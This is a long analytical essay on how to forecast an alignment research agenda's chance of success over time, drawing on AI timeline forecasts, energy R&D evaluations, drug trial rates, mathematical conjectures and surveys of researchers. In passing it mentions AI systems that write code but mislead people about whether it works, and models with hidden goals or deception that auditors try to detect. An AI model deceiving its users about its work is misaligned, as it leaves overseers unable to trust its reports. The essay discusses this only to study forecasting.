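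Forecast dates can also move because the conditions attached to them change. In August the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Its supplementary materials had implied that it adjusted for slowdowns, but some of its forecasters had been explicitly leaving them out. Part of any difference between its April and August dates could therefore come from this clarification. Someone who expects a slowdown also has to move the August dates later before using them to weight a success curve.

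### News that affects both parts

Some news is both deadline news and agenda news. News counts as agenda news if it would change the agenda's chance of success even if the researchers were guaranteed ten years. They can ask separately whether it changes when they expect the deadline.

Suppose the agenda develops the network-reading tools from the earlier example, which had a 54% chance of success in ten years if the design of dangerous AI is familiar and 19% if it is new. A developer then demonstrates a new design that learns much faster. The researchers raise the probability that dangerous AI will have a new design from 40% to 80% and also adopt the shorter deadlines. The chance of success with ten years guaranteed falls from 40% to 26%.

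The headline estimate falls from 37% to about 13%, assuming for simplicity that each deadline forecast applies equally to both designs. The new deadlines alone would have lowered it to 20.5%, and the new curve alone to 23.6%. Shorter timelines therefore explain only part of the fall; the tools also now look much less likely to work on the AI that matters.

AI that speeds up research is harder to classify because it can both bring the deadline forward and help the agenda. Suppose AI assistants double the pace of all AI development, so that each possible deadline arrives in half the time. If they also double the pace of the whole safety agenda, the two changes cancel out and the headline estimate stays at 37%. But if the agenda goes only 1.2 times faster, because the assistants help only with testing, the headline estimate falls to about 25% (with straight lines joining the points of the curve),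 even though the method is as promising as before.

METR's factor of two describes progress in AI capabilities at one company, so safety research there may not have sped up as much. A forecaster can separate the effect of better AI assistants from the promise of the method by publishing the revised curve twice, once with the AI assistance assumed in the old effort path and once with the assistance assumed in the new one.

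Progress on an agenda can bring the deadline closer. In the August update from the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead says that "epistemics and alignment" may be what holds back the automated coder. A company still needs human engineers if its AI systems write excellent code but mislead people about whether it works. If an alignment agenda fixed this, the company could automate more of its research and might reach dangerous AI sooner. The researchers would then have to count their success as both good agenda news and bad deadline news, and it isn't obvious in advance which effect would be larger.

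### Years that pass without success

A year in which nothing seems to happen also changes both parts. The researchers have used up a year without succeeding, but dangerous AI hasn't arrived either. If the original curve was right and *t* years have passed without success, the chance of success within N more years is:

(F(t + N) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

The formula removes the probability of success in the first *t* years and rescales what remains. For the original 37% agenda, suppose that two years have passed without success and that dangerous AI didn't arrive at the two-year deadline. The possible deadlines are now three, eight and eighteen years away, and the headline estimate is still about 37%. The lost time lowers the estimate, but ruling out the two-year deadline, which gave the agenda the least chance of success, raises it by about as much.

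How much a lack of results should lower an agenda's estimated chance of success depends on when the forecaster expected results. For example, the theory and shortcut agendas from the beginning had equal chances of success at ten years, but five years without success may lower those chances by different amounts.

| Chance of success | Theory agenda | Shortcut agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Within five years, at the start | 8% | 27% |
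| Within five more years, after five without success | 24% | 4% |
| With unlimited time, at the start | 90% | 31% |
| With unlimited time, after five years without success | 89% | 5% |

The theory agenda's chance of success has hardly changed, because almost no one expected it to succeed so soon. The shortcut agenda now has very little chance, even if no single experiment refuted it. These estimates assume that the work followed the stated effort path. If half of the shortcut agenda's staff left in the first year, its lack of success so far would be weaker evidence against it.

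An author can avoid this accounting by publishing the same curve every year and counting from the new date. Repeating "a 27% chance within five years" five years later is a large upward revision, even though the wording is unchanged, because the original curve now implies 4% for the next five years. The author ought to give a reason for the increase.

Comparing deadline forecasts requires the same care, because time passes between them. The Metaculus median for weakly general AI moved back fourteen months over nearly ten months, so the expected wait grew by only a little over four months, from about 20 months to 24.

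### A new success criterion

An author can also raise a success curve by adopting an easier criterion for success. Suppose success for the 37% agenda originally meant finding nine out of ten hidden goals in a new kind of model. After disappointing experiments, the researchers lower their estimated chances of this to 3%, 12%, 28% and 40%. They then adopt an easier criterion, that the tools give auditors useful evidence about hidden goals, and estimate their chances of meeting it at 15%, 40%, 60% and 70%. With the original deadlines, the published headline estimate rises from 37% to 54.5%, but under the original criterion it would have fallen to about 26%.

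Researchers sometimes have good reason to change the criterion. They may have learned that developers only need useful evidence, or that the original test measured the wrong thing. But they should publish the new curve under both criteria at least once, so that readers can see how much of the change comes from the research. Similarly, a forecaster who switches from predicting when an automated coder will arrive to predicting when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive should publish both dates at least once, because they are estimates of different events.

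### Hiding a failing agenda behind shorter timelines

Suppose an important experiment fails and the curve for the agenda estimated at 37% falls to 5%, 15%, 25% and 30%. In the same month, the deadline probabilities move to 40%, 35%, 15% and 10%. The author announces that the chance of success has fallen from 37% to 14% because timelines shortened.

The shorter timelines alone would have lowered the estimate to 20.5%. If the deadlines had not changed, the revised view of the agenda would still have lowered it to 22.5%. The agenda's chance of success given twenty years of research has dropped from 55% to 30%, so it is less likely to succeed even if a treaty provides that much time.

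An author who divides the fall in the estimate between the deadline and the failed experiment can still make the agenda look better by choosing which to count first. The experiment accounts for 6.5 points of the fall if the author counts the deadline first, and 14.5 points if the author counts it second. An author who chooses the first order can truthfully report that most of the fall came from the deadline.

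An outsider can check whether new deadlines account for the whole fall in an estimate if the author has kept dated copies of the success curve, the deadline forecast, the success criterion, the effort path and the event that stands in for the deadline. The old success curve matters most, because a reader can combine it with the new deadlines and compare the result with the revised estimate.

Predicting results that will arrive before any plausible deadline also helps. The author might give a 60% chance that the tools find a planted goal in a small model within a year. Suppose the agenda's chance of success given ten years of research is 60% if they succeed and 10% if they fail, which averages to the original 40%. If the tools fail, readers know that the author's ten-year estimate should drop to about 10%. Shorter timelines can't explain the drop, because the estimate already assumes ten years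 of research.

A forecast of AI capabilities shows how such records can expose a mistake. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, predicted that the best model's 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. At the time, the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours. By early March, a newer model had reached about 12 hours, more than half of the doublings she had expected for the whole year. Ten months before her forecasts were due, Cotra (2026) called them much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She cautioned that the new measurement was very noisy, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

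The AI Futures forecasters could be equally specific about their error. In August, Kokotajlo's version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. Lifland and colleagues read METR's report as implying a speedup of about that size, so they published the 4% figure and began looking for what had gone wrong in the model. They linked to a saved copy of Kokotajlo's August forecast so that readers could check what he had believed before the report came out.

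## How other research fields estimate success over time

Energy experts have been estimating the chance of research success for stated dates and budgets since at least the mid-2000s. Analysts of drug development can calculate success rates from thousands of past trials, and mathematicians can count solved and unsolved conjectures going back centuries. Alignment has a much shorter record, so forecasters have to borrow methods from these fields, though some require data that alignment doesn't have.

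### Energy research with and without government funding

The US Department of Energy (DOE) calculated the benefits of its research programmes by assuming that they would meet their technical goals. In *Prospective Evaluation of Applied Energy Research and Development at DOE (Phase One)* (2005), the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, set out a way to estimate how likely they were to do so. It defined success as meeting a programme's stated goals with the money, staff and management that experts expected the programme to have. The goal and completion date had to be clear enough for anyone to check afterwards whether the programme had succeeded.

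Official goals were sometimes unsuitable as measures of success. The Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles aimed to build a car with many new features, but its participants understood that they probably wouldn't build it and would produce useful technologies along the way. An alignment agenda that aims at a complete theory of networks' goals may be similar. Its leaders might give a 3% chance of the complete theory and a 40% chance of a partial one that developers can use, and readers would need both numbers.

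The council also explained how to combine the chances of separate components. If a programme needs two components and each has a 60% chance of working, the programme has a 36% chance. If either component would be enough, it has an 84% chance. Both calculations assume that the components succeed or fail independently, and the council warned panels to check this. For example, two alignment methods might both work only if trained networks have stable aims. If there is a 60% chance of that, and both methods would then work, the chance that at least one works is 60% rather than 84%.

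By 2007 the method had become a decision tree, with one branch for a technology with programme funding and another for the same technology without that funding. The National Academies' *Guidance on Prospective Benefits Evaluation* illustrates this with invented numbers for a lighting programme.

| Best result achieved by US industry | With DOE funding | Without DOE funding |
|---|---|---|
| 150 lumens per watt | 10% | 0% |
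| 100 lumens per watt | 50% | 30% |
| No advance | 40% | 70% |

Once the chance of success in other countries and a dollar value for each outcome are included, the example's expected benefit is $3,136 million with the funding and $2,323 million without it. The programme is therefore worth the difference, $813 million. An alignment funder who skipped this subtraction could wrongly credit a grant with an agenda's whole 40% chance of success, when other people would have done much of the work anyway.

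The panels calculated benefits for three possible futures: the government's standard energy forecast, high oil and gas prices, and limits on carbon emissions. The National Academies discouraged reviewers from assigning probabilities to these futures and averaging the results. A politician considering emissions limits could then look at only the results for that future. Keeping an agenda's success curve separate from the deadline forecast helps readers in the same way.

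### Carbon capture in 2012, 2017 and 2022

The National Research Council's *Report of the Panel on DOE's Carbon Sequestration Program* contains something very close to a success curve. DOE's goal for 2012 was to capture 90% of the carbon dioxide from power plants and store it underground while raising the cost of energy by no more than 10%. The panel estimated how much capture and storage would add to the cost of electricity in 2012, 2017 and 2022, with and without DOE's research.

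Each panelist first gave probabilities for four ranges of added cost in 2012. They then gave probabilities for 2017 given each possible 2012 result, and for 2022 given each possible pair of earlier results. An alignment forecaster could do the same by stating an agenda's chance of success in ten years given each result it might have after five.

With a carbon tax of $100 a ton and no DOE research, the panelists expected an added cost of 35% in 2012 on average, with individual estimates from 32% to 39%. They disagreed more about 2017 and 2022. For 2017 they expected 28% without DOE's research and 24% with it, a difference of four percentage points. In its own calculations, DOE assumed 57% without its research and 10% with it, a difference of 47 points. The panel found the 10% very optimistic, and thought the 57% was quite pessimistic because a carbon tax would give private companies a strong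 reason to do the research themselves.

An earlier panel had valued the same programme at $35 billion, ten times the new panel's $3.5 billion. The National Research Council attributes the difference mainly to the new panel's closer attention to competing technologies and to what would happen without DOE. Two groups of experts can therefore differ tenfold on the value of a programme even if they agree about the laboratory results. The new panel also thought that DOE's analysts were under pressure to show that the programme could meet its goals, and recommended shielding them from that pressure. Alignment has a similar problem when only the people who run an agenda estimate its chances of success.

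The National Research Council's *Results of Applying the Methodology* (2007) reports on six programmes, including carbon capture, that expert panels assessed in late 2005. Several panels concluded that their programme was very unlikely to meet its goals on schedule but might still do a lot of good if it took longer or achieved less. An estimate of only the chance of meeting the official goal by the official date would have left out these later or smaller benefits. Some programmes' budgets had also been falling for years while their goals stayed the same, so the planned effort over time was already out of date.

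Carbon capture's later progress was disappointing. By fiscal year 2015, Congress had provided nearly $7 billion for research, development and demonstration since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Carbon Capture and Sequestration*. The United States still had no commercial venture that captured, transported and injected carbon dioxide on an industrial scale solely to store it.

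This doesn't show that the panel was wrong, because its estimates assumed a carbon tax of $100 or $300 a ton from 2012, and the United States never introduced one. Nobody can fairly score a forecast whose conditions never came about. An alignment forecast that assumes a ten-year freeze on AI development will have the same problem if there is no freeze. A forecaster who wants a track record should therefore also publish a curve for the effort path they expect.

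### Solar experts and the price of solar panels

Baker, Chon and Keisler (2009), in *Advanced solar R&D*, put expert judgments about advanced solar cells into an economic model to find out how research spending might change the cost of cutting emissions. They asked experts for the probability of success given a particular funding trajectory, and the model ran to 2095 in fifteen-year steps, according to the trade publication Reliable Plant. An alignment survey could ask its question in the same form, but it would first need a definition of success as clear as one based on a solar cell's cost and efficiency.

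A larger survey shows how far solar experts disagreed. In *Expert Assessments of Future Photovoltaic Technologies*, Curtright, Morgan and Keith (2008) asked 18 experts about 26 solar technologies, and 14 of the experts gave detailed estimates under four government policies. The answers suggested that at least one technology would very likely reach $1.20 per watt of capacity by 2030, but only 7 of the 18 experts gave better-than-even odds that any would reach $0.30 by then.

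By about 2020, solar panels were selling for less than $0.30 per watt, so most of these experts were too pessimistic about the price. Manufacturing also expanded enormously, mostly in China, and some of their error may have been in predicting how much effort would go into solar power rather than how much a given effort would improve the technology. The experts partly anticipated this, since most of them told Curtright and colleagues that research would improve efficiency the most, while incentives to install panels would lower the price the most.

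Forecasters have often underestimated renewable energy, but they have overestimated nuclear power and bioenergy with carbon capture, so it would be a mistake to correct for the underestimates by making every research forecast more optimistic. Famous mistakes aren't much help either. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903. People repeat the story because he was so wrong, but they rarely repeat the many gloomy forecasts that came true.

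Estimates also depend on which experts are asked. Across many energy surveys, private-sector experts have generally been more confident than academics and government experts, and Europeans more confident than Americans. Bosetti, Catenacci and colleagues (2012), in *The Future Prospect of PV and CSP Solar Technologies*, asked sixteen European experts from universities, companies and international institutions how research spending would affect solar costs. Diaz Anadon, Baker and colleagues, in *Expert Views — and Disagreements — About the Potential of Energy Technology R&D*, pooled three large sets of these energy surveys and found median cost reductions of around 20% at the research budgets the surveys considered. Larger budgets sometimes made experts less certain about the outcome, because the extra money made very good results possible but not guaranteed.

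Energy experts could at least see what a solar panel cost in 2008 and how quickly the price had been falling. Alignment has no comparable measure, and two researchers can disagree about whether the last five years brought any progress.

### Counting drugs that pass each stage

Drug developers rely much less on opinion. A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. The first tests its safety, the second checks for signs that it works, and the third compares it with existing treatment or a placebo in a larger group. Regulators then decide whether to approve it. Analysts can count how many drugs enter each stage and how many move on to the next.

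Suppose 50% of drugs pass the first phase, 30% of those pass the second, 60% of those pass the third, and regulators approve 90% of those. A drug starting human trials then has about an 8% chance of approval. These are round numbers, but the real proportion is also roughly one in ten. Once the drug has passed the second phase, its chance rises to 54%, and calculating this doesn't require its inventor's opinion. Combining these rates with the usual length of each phase gives a success curve, which stays near zero for years because a drug can't skip phases.

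The rates are reliable because they are based on so many drugs. If 300 out of 1,000 drugs pass a phase, the underlying pass rate is probably within about three percentage points of 30%. If one out of five alignment agendas succeeds, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 70%. The count also must not treat drugs still in trials as failures.

Alignment agendas have no standard phases and no regulator to decide when one has worked. Researchers could still define phases for a particular kind of method. A technique for removing deception might have to work on a small model, then on a frontier model, and then against another team trying to defeat it. Anthropic's automated researchers made 1,601 attempts at fixing known failures in a single study. With that many attempts, researchers could measure how often a fix that works on a small model also works on a large one.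 That rate would be much less useful for judging an agenda that needs a new theory, which may only ever be attempted once.

### How long conjectures stay open

A mathematical conjecture is a better comparison for a theory agenda, because nobody knows in advance whether a proof exists or what it will require. The time to find a proof varies widely. Fermat's last theorem dates from 1637 and had no complete proof until the 1990s. The Poincaré conjecture, about the shape of three-dimensional spaces, took about a century to prove. The Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, has been open since 1859.

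One way to summarise such a record is by its half-life, the time for half of the conjectures to be settled. If the half-life were 100 years and the chance of being settled were the same every year, a conjecture would have about a 3% chance of being settled within five years and 13% within twenty.

Famous conjectures are a biased sample because many became famous by staying open for so long. A problem solved within a month may never get a name, so a list of famous problems makes mathematics look slower than it is. Leaving out the problems that are still open has the opposite effect, since it removes the longest waits. Nobody records how many people worked on each problem, so the half-life is in calendar years and doesn't specify how research effort changed over time.

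Mathematics has a very clear test of success, which most of alignment lacks. But a conjecture can be settled by a counterexample as well as by a proof. If someone proved that an alignment agenda could never work, that would settle the question without giving its researchers a solution. A forecaster who bases an estimate on how often conjectures are settled should therefore count only the ones that were proved.

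### A base rate for an untested programme

A forecaster who has no trials to count and doesn't trust anyone's opinion can start from how long a programme has gone without success. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains Tom Davidson's method for forecasting AGI this way. His report for Open Philanthropy used the method to reach a central estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. A forecaster can apply it to an alignment agenda just as easily.

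The forecaster chooses a probability p that the programme succeeds in its first year. Each failed year then lowers the chance for the next one. After T failed years, the chance of success in the following year is 1/(1/p + T). With p = 1/50, this starts at 2% and falls to 1 in 55, or about 1.8%, after five failures. Multiplying the chances of failing in each of the next n years, and subtracting the result from one, gives:

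chance of success within n more years = n / (T + 1/p − 1 + n)

With p = 1/50 and five failed years, the chance of success is 5/59 (about 8%) over the next five years and 20/74 (27%) over the next twenty. The choice of p affects the result much more than the five failures do.

| More years of research, after five without success | p = 1/20 | p = 1/50 | p = 1/200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 4% | 1% |
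| 5 | 17% | 8% | 2% |
| 10 | 29% | 16% | 5% |
| 20 | 45% | 27% | 9% |

A traditional rule sets p at one half when the forecaster knows only that success and failure are both possible. Epoch AI points out that this rule would have required the founders of AI research to give AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. Davidson instead chose p by looking at other ambitious technologies that scientists were trying to build, technologies that had transformed society, and mathematical conjectures. A forecaster can do the same for alignment, but comparing it with conjectures will give a much lower p than comparing it with successful engineering projects.

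The method also depends on what counts as one attempt. Davidson's overall 8% combines estimates from three definitions. His central estimate was 4% when each calendar year counted as an attempt, 8% when each 1% increase in total researcher-years counted, and 15% when each 1% increase in the computing power of the largest AI system counted. If the alignment field keeps growing by 20% a year, there will be about 18 attempts a year under the researcher-year definition. The forecaster is therefore assuming how research effort will change over time, even if the formula contains only years.

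The formula sets no upper limit on the chance of eventual success, but a forecaster can add one. If they initially gave the agenda a 60% chance of being workable, five years without success lower this to about 58%. The chance of success within twenty more years is then about 16% instead of 27%.

The formula also leaves out what the researchers learned during the failed years. Researchers on one agenda might have spent five years removing every obstacle but the last, while those on another spent five years discovering that their main idea doesn't work. If both agendas started with the same p, the formula gives both a 27% chance of success within twenty years. A forecaster can start from this figure and adjust it to fit the evidence, but should publish the starting point so that readers can see how much of the final estimate comes from the agenda's own results.

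## What groups say when asked how long alignment will take

In the summer of 2022, fourteen people met in London to discuss AI safety. They drew their forecasts for AGI on a whiteboard, and the combined result was close to the Metaculus forecast at the time. Then they tried to draw when alignment would be solved. Very few of them had ever estimated this, and the few who drew anything ended at 2037, fifteen years away.

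A forum post about the meeting used that date to estimate the probability that alignment would be solved before weak AGI arrives. Its author assumed that the solution date follows a normal distribution with a mean of 2037 and a standard deviation of 10 years, which puts about two-thirds of the probability between 2027 and 2047. A simulation then repeatedly drew a random solution date from this distribution and a random date for weak AGI from the Metaculus forecast. The solution came first in 58.73% of the draws.

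Four digits is far more precision than a few whiteboard drawings can support, though the author did say that the bell curve was only an illustration. Nobody at the meeting specified an agenda or a success criterion. The post suggested a criterion for later use, requiring a panel of 15 recognised experts to be, on average, more than 75%, 85% or 95% sure that a proposed solution would make advanced AI increase human flourishing. People could check whether a solution met this criterion, but meeting it would show only that the experts were convinced.

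The bell curve also puts the chance of success close to 100% given enough years, and it implies about a 7% chance that somebody had already solved alignment before the meeting.

A commenter objected that the calculation treats the two dates as independent, and the author agreed that they probably aren't. For example, AI assistants that speed up safety research would probably also bring AGI closer. Suppose AGI dates also follow a bell curve, with a mean of 2032 and a standard deviation of 8 years. If the dates are independent, alignment comes first 35% of the time. With a correlation of 0.8, it comes first only 20% of the time, because when alignment comes early, AGI usually does too. If people expected alignment to come first, the correlation would raise its chances instead.

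### The same curve in December 2026

More than four years later, nobody has solved alignment, so we should remove the part of the bell curve before December 2026, which holds about 16% of the probability, and rescale the rest. This moves the date by which alignment has even odds of being solved from 2037 to 2039. The same correction applies to any agenda that has gone some years without success.

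The deadlines also need updating. Many of the AGI dates drawn in 2022 must have fallen after 2037 for the solution to come first more than half the time, and such dates now look late. The table uses fixed deadlines of August 2028 and October 2032, which are close to the dates Metaculus forecasters gave in mid-2026 for weakly general and general AI, respectively. It also includes the earlier dates that forecasters gave in late October. The last column assumes a 60% chance, as of 2022, that alignment could ever be solved.

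| Deadline | Original 2022 curve | Past years removed | Past years removed, 60% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | 18% | 2% | 1% |
| August 2028 | 20% | 5% | 3% |
| November 2030 | 27% | 13% | 7% |
| October 2032 | 34% | 21% | 12% |

The reworked chances for the two mid-2026 deadlines are about 5% and 21%. Without the correction they would be 20% and 34%, but most of that 20% is the chance of success in years that have already passed. Both figures are now points on a success curve for the whole field, at roughly 20 months and just under six years. They illustrate the method and are not a forecast, because the curve still comes from a few drawings made in 2022.

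### Whether alignment will come in time

Two years after the London meeting, AE Studio, which does its own alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). It recruited almost all of them through a post on the forum LessWrong and offered to donate $40 to AI safety organisations for each eligible response. About 18% of the sample said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation, and only about 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more.

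The researchers rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One statement was that current alignment research is on track to solve alignment before AGI, and the most common answer was "somewhat disagree". This is a headline estimate in words, so it doesn't show whether the researchers doubted the research or doubted that there was enough time. But most of them did not expect AGI within five years, so at least some probably thought that more than five years might not be enough.

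Berg and colleagues also asked the researchers how promising they found different directions. Evaluations (tests of what models can and will do) and interpretability ranked highest, followed by methods that work directly on current models, such as removing deception, then getting AI systems to solve alignment, and finally theoretical work. The answers don't include a timeframe, so a low rating for theory could mean that a respondent thought it probably wouldn't work or that it would take thirty years. Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability are popular because people can make visible progress on them quickly. They have a reason to play down this result, since they favour neglected approaches, which they say would mostly count as theory, but their explanation is plausible.

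The answers are also more than two years old. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that fewer people now expect that researchers must get alignment right on the first try, because developers release models in small steps and can correct mistakes between them. A repeat of the survey might find both more optimism about the research and shorter timelines, and the "on track" question would again combine the two in one answer.

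On Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved before the creation of "weak" Artificial General Intelligence?*, 212 forecasters give a median probability of 1% and a mean of 4.5%. The control problem is broader than alignment because, as Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines* explains, it also includes other approaches, such as limiting what an AI system can do. Even so, both figures are far below the 58.73% from the London exercise, which was also about a solution before weak AGI.

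The 1% is a headline estimate, and it may be low largely because the deadline is short. If weak AGI arrives in September 2027, the fairly hopeful London curve gives only a 2% chance of a solution by then. Someone who expects alignment to take until about 2039 and someone who thinks it is impossible could therefore give nearly the same answer.

### Difficulty, and two questions that come close to a curve

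AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI, runs the largest series of surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading venues. They were about 15% of those contacted, and most worked on AI in general rather than on alignment.

Some of the questions began with a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". When asked about this problem, 54% of respondents called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% called it harder or much harder than other problems in AI. Respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

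These answers give neither a curve nor a headline estimate. "Harder than other problems in AI" could mean five years or fifty, depending on how long the respondent expects the other problems to take. The surveyors used a format that would have worked when they asked about 39 tasks that AI might learn to do. They collected pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 50% chance within ten years.

Two other questions in the same survey come closer. Grace and colleagues asked 912 respondents whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. The median answer was "unlikely" (10–40%), and only a fifth gave better than even odds. They asked roughly 650 respondents whether at least some leading systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. The median answer was an "even chance" (40–60%).

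The two questions about honest explanations, one looking five years ahead and the other twenty, have different criteria for success. The 2028 question is about typical systems, while a single trustworthy system would be enough in 2043, so the answers are not two points on the same success curve. Some of the rise from "unlikely" to "even chance" may come from the easier criterion. The questions would have measured what a funder needs if they had used the same wording for both years and specified a research agenda and the amount of effort over time.

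Metaculus has a question worded the same way for several AGI arrival dates, but it is about catastrophe. In the forecasts on *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022), the risk is 50% if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2029, 28% if it arrives in the 2030s, 16% between 2040 and 2059, and 15% between 2060 and 2099. The chance of avoiding catastrophe therefore rises from 50% to 85% and nearly levels off after 2040.

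These forecasts can't serve as the success curve of an agenda, or even of the field, because forecasters may think later AGI is safer for reasons other than alignment research. For example, governments will have had time to prepare, or the first dangerous systems will be easier to control. The forecasts are also about years that turn out to be available, rather than years that a treaty grants. Still, forecasters can evidently give a separate answer for each period.

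### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked how likely each alignment agenda is to succeed within a given number of years. Some asked instead about the chance of catastrophe and the arrival of AGI. In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers concerned with AI safety and other threats to humanity's survival gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. Neither answer includes an estimate of what research might achieve in the seven years before that date.

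*Prioritization of Risks* is the closest to varying the effort instead of the time.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated AI risks in several rounds and saw summaries of one another's answers between rounds. They considered scenarios with different levels of mitigation. On the risk that AI pursues goals of its own, one expert thought that pragmatic measures would reduce the danger only "by a relatively small amount". The experts were judging a whole risk rather than an agenda, but the same rounds of feedback would suit a survey about success curves, because specialists could explain to the others why a method might stall.

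A panel of 15 people, including the blogger Scott Alexander and the philosopher Jeff Sebo, took part in *Community polls on alignment controversies II*. One reader commented that the questions needed much more detail before he could give a probabilistic forecast. For instance, he could read "post-AGI" as describing something that had already happened or something that never would.

Forecasters have had more success with measurable questions about capabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predictions) said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. An alignment question could be just as specific, such as when auditors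 will find nine out of ten planted goals in a model of a stated size.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Even a well-defined question can produce two different curves, depending on how it is asked. AI Impacts (2022) asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents gave the number of years until they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI, while others gave the probability that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years.

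The 2023 survey used both formats again and randomly assigned each respondent to one, so the two groups should have had similar beliefs. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists each group's median answers.

| Fixed probability | Median number of years | Fixed year | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | In 10 years | 10% |
| 50% | 20 | In 20 years | 30% |
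| 90% | 50 | In 40 years | 50% |

People who had to name a year put the 50% mark at 20 years. People who had to name a probability gave only 30% for that date and reached 50% at 40 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the same twofold gap, with the 50% mark at 17 years for the first group and 34 for the second. They don't know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally to get their published date of 2047.

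If question format has a similar effect on answers about alignment, it alone could change an agenda's stated chance of success at twenty years by 20 percentage points. Using different formats for the deadline and the success curve could also distort a headline estimate. Suppose a group has the same beliefs about when AGI will arrive as about when an agenda will succeed, and its answers to both questions match the table. If surveyors use the same format for both questions, the chance of success by the median deadline is 50%. If they ask for the deadline as a year and for success as a probability, the median deadline is 20 years and the chance of success by then is 30%. If they swap the formats, the median deadline is 40 years and the chance is about 77%, assuming a straight line between the answers at 20 and 50 years.

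For a success curve, asking for the probability of success after fixed numbers of years works better than asking how many years a given probability would take, because some agendas can never work. A researcher who thinks an agenda has at most a 31% chance of success, however long the research lasts, can't say when it will reach 50%, but can give its probability for 2, 5, 10 and 20 years and for unlimited time. A survey that asks for years would at least need a "never" option. Without one, people may write enormous numbers. When respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of automating every occupation, their median answer was 70 and their mean was 784,000.

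Surveyors should still give the other format to a random part of the sample and publish the results separately. Readers could then see how much of the curve depends on the format, and anyone combining the curve with a deadline forecast could use answers in the same format as the forecast.

Turning the answers into a curve can also distort them. AI Impacts fitted each person's three answers with a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves that often can't pass through all three points because it has only two adjustable numbers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski found that using more flexible curves made little difference to the average AI forecast. The choice could matter much more for alignment, because a gamma curve always climbs to 100%. If someone gave an agenda at most a 31% chance of ever succeeding, the fitted curve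 would still show it as certain to succeed eventually.

Averaging can hide a split between experts. Adamczewski found that answers about the chance of every occupation being automated by 2080 or 2100 clustered near zero and near 100%. Experts could split the same way on an alignment agenda if they disagree about whether its central idea is sound. If half of them give it a 5% chance of success with twenty years of research and half give it 85%, the average is 45%, which none of them gave. Adamczewski recommends showing the range that contains the middle half of the answers.

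Small changes in the event being forecast can matter even more than the format. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes a December 2024 survey in which respondents gave even odds of machines doing every task by 2042. For automating every occupation, which sounds almost the same, they gave even odds by 2098, 56 years later, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023 and suggest several possible causes, including that respondents considered four occupations before answering the question about all occupations. An alignment survey that first takes people through the obstacles to an agenda might likewise get a lower curve than one that starts with the agenda's results so far.

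Very low estimates may be especially sensitive to how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the way they were asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw example odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are probably less suggestible, but researchers who report a 1% chance of solving alignment from a survey should publish the exact question and any examples that came before it.

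## Researchers' own estimates and how they were revised

A researcher who publishes a plan and revisits it every year leaves a more useful record than a one-time survey, because readers can see which beliefs changed and sometimes why. Few people in alignment do this. John Wentworth has written about his agenda at the end of every year since 2021. He is unusually open, but readers often still can't tell whether he changed his mind about the research or about the time available.

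### Wentworth's odds, 2021 to 2025

In *The Plan*, Wentworth proposed to clear up basic confusions about agency, such as how to tell whether a trained network contains something with goals, and then to build AI that learns human values and acts on them. He gave this plan a better than even chance of success, with a median estimate of 10 to 15 years until AGI. He also expected that within about five years the field would go from not knowing which questions to ask to having a general roadmap and tools. His optimism depended heavily on this five-year estimate, which he made by eyeballing the rate of progress and adding a gut feeling.

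Wentworth's figure of 18 to 24 months is how close he thought AGI would have to be before timelines mattered much to his choice of work. With more time than that, he thought even partial progress on the basics would be worth more than anything else he could do. If he learned that AGI was two years away, he would spend a few more months on his algorithms for extracting concepts from networks, and then mostly apply them to interpretability. So a shorter deadline would lower his chance of success long before it changed his daily work.

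These numbers determine very little of a success curve. An agenda's headline estimate can't exceed its ceiling, so Wentworth must have thought the plan had a better than even chance of working eventually. Beyond that, the curve could have almost any shape, as with the two invented agendas that shared a 30% estimate.

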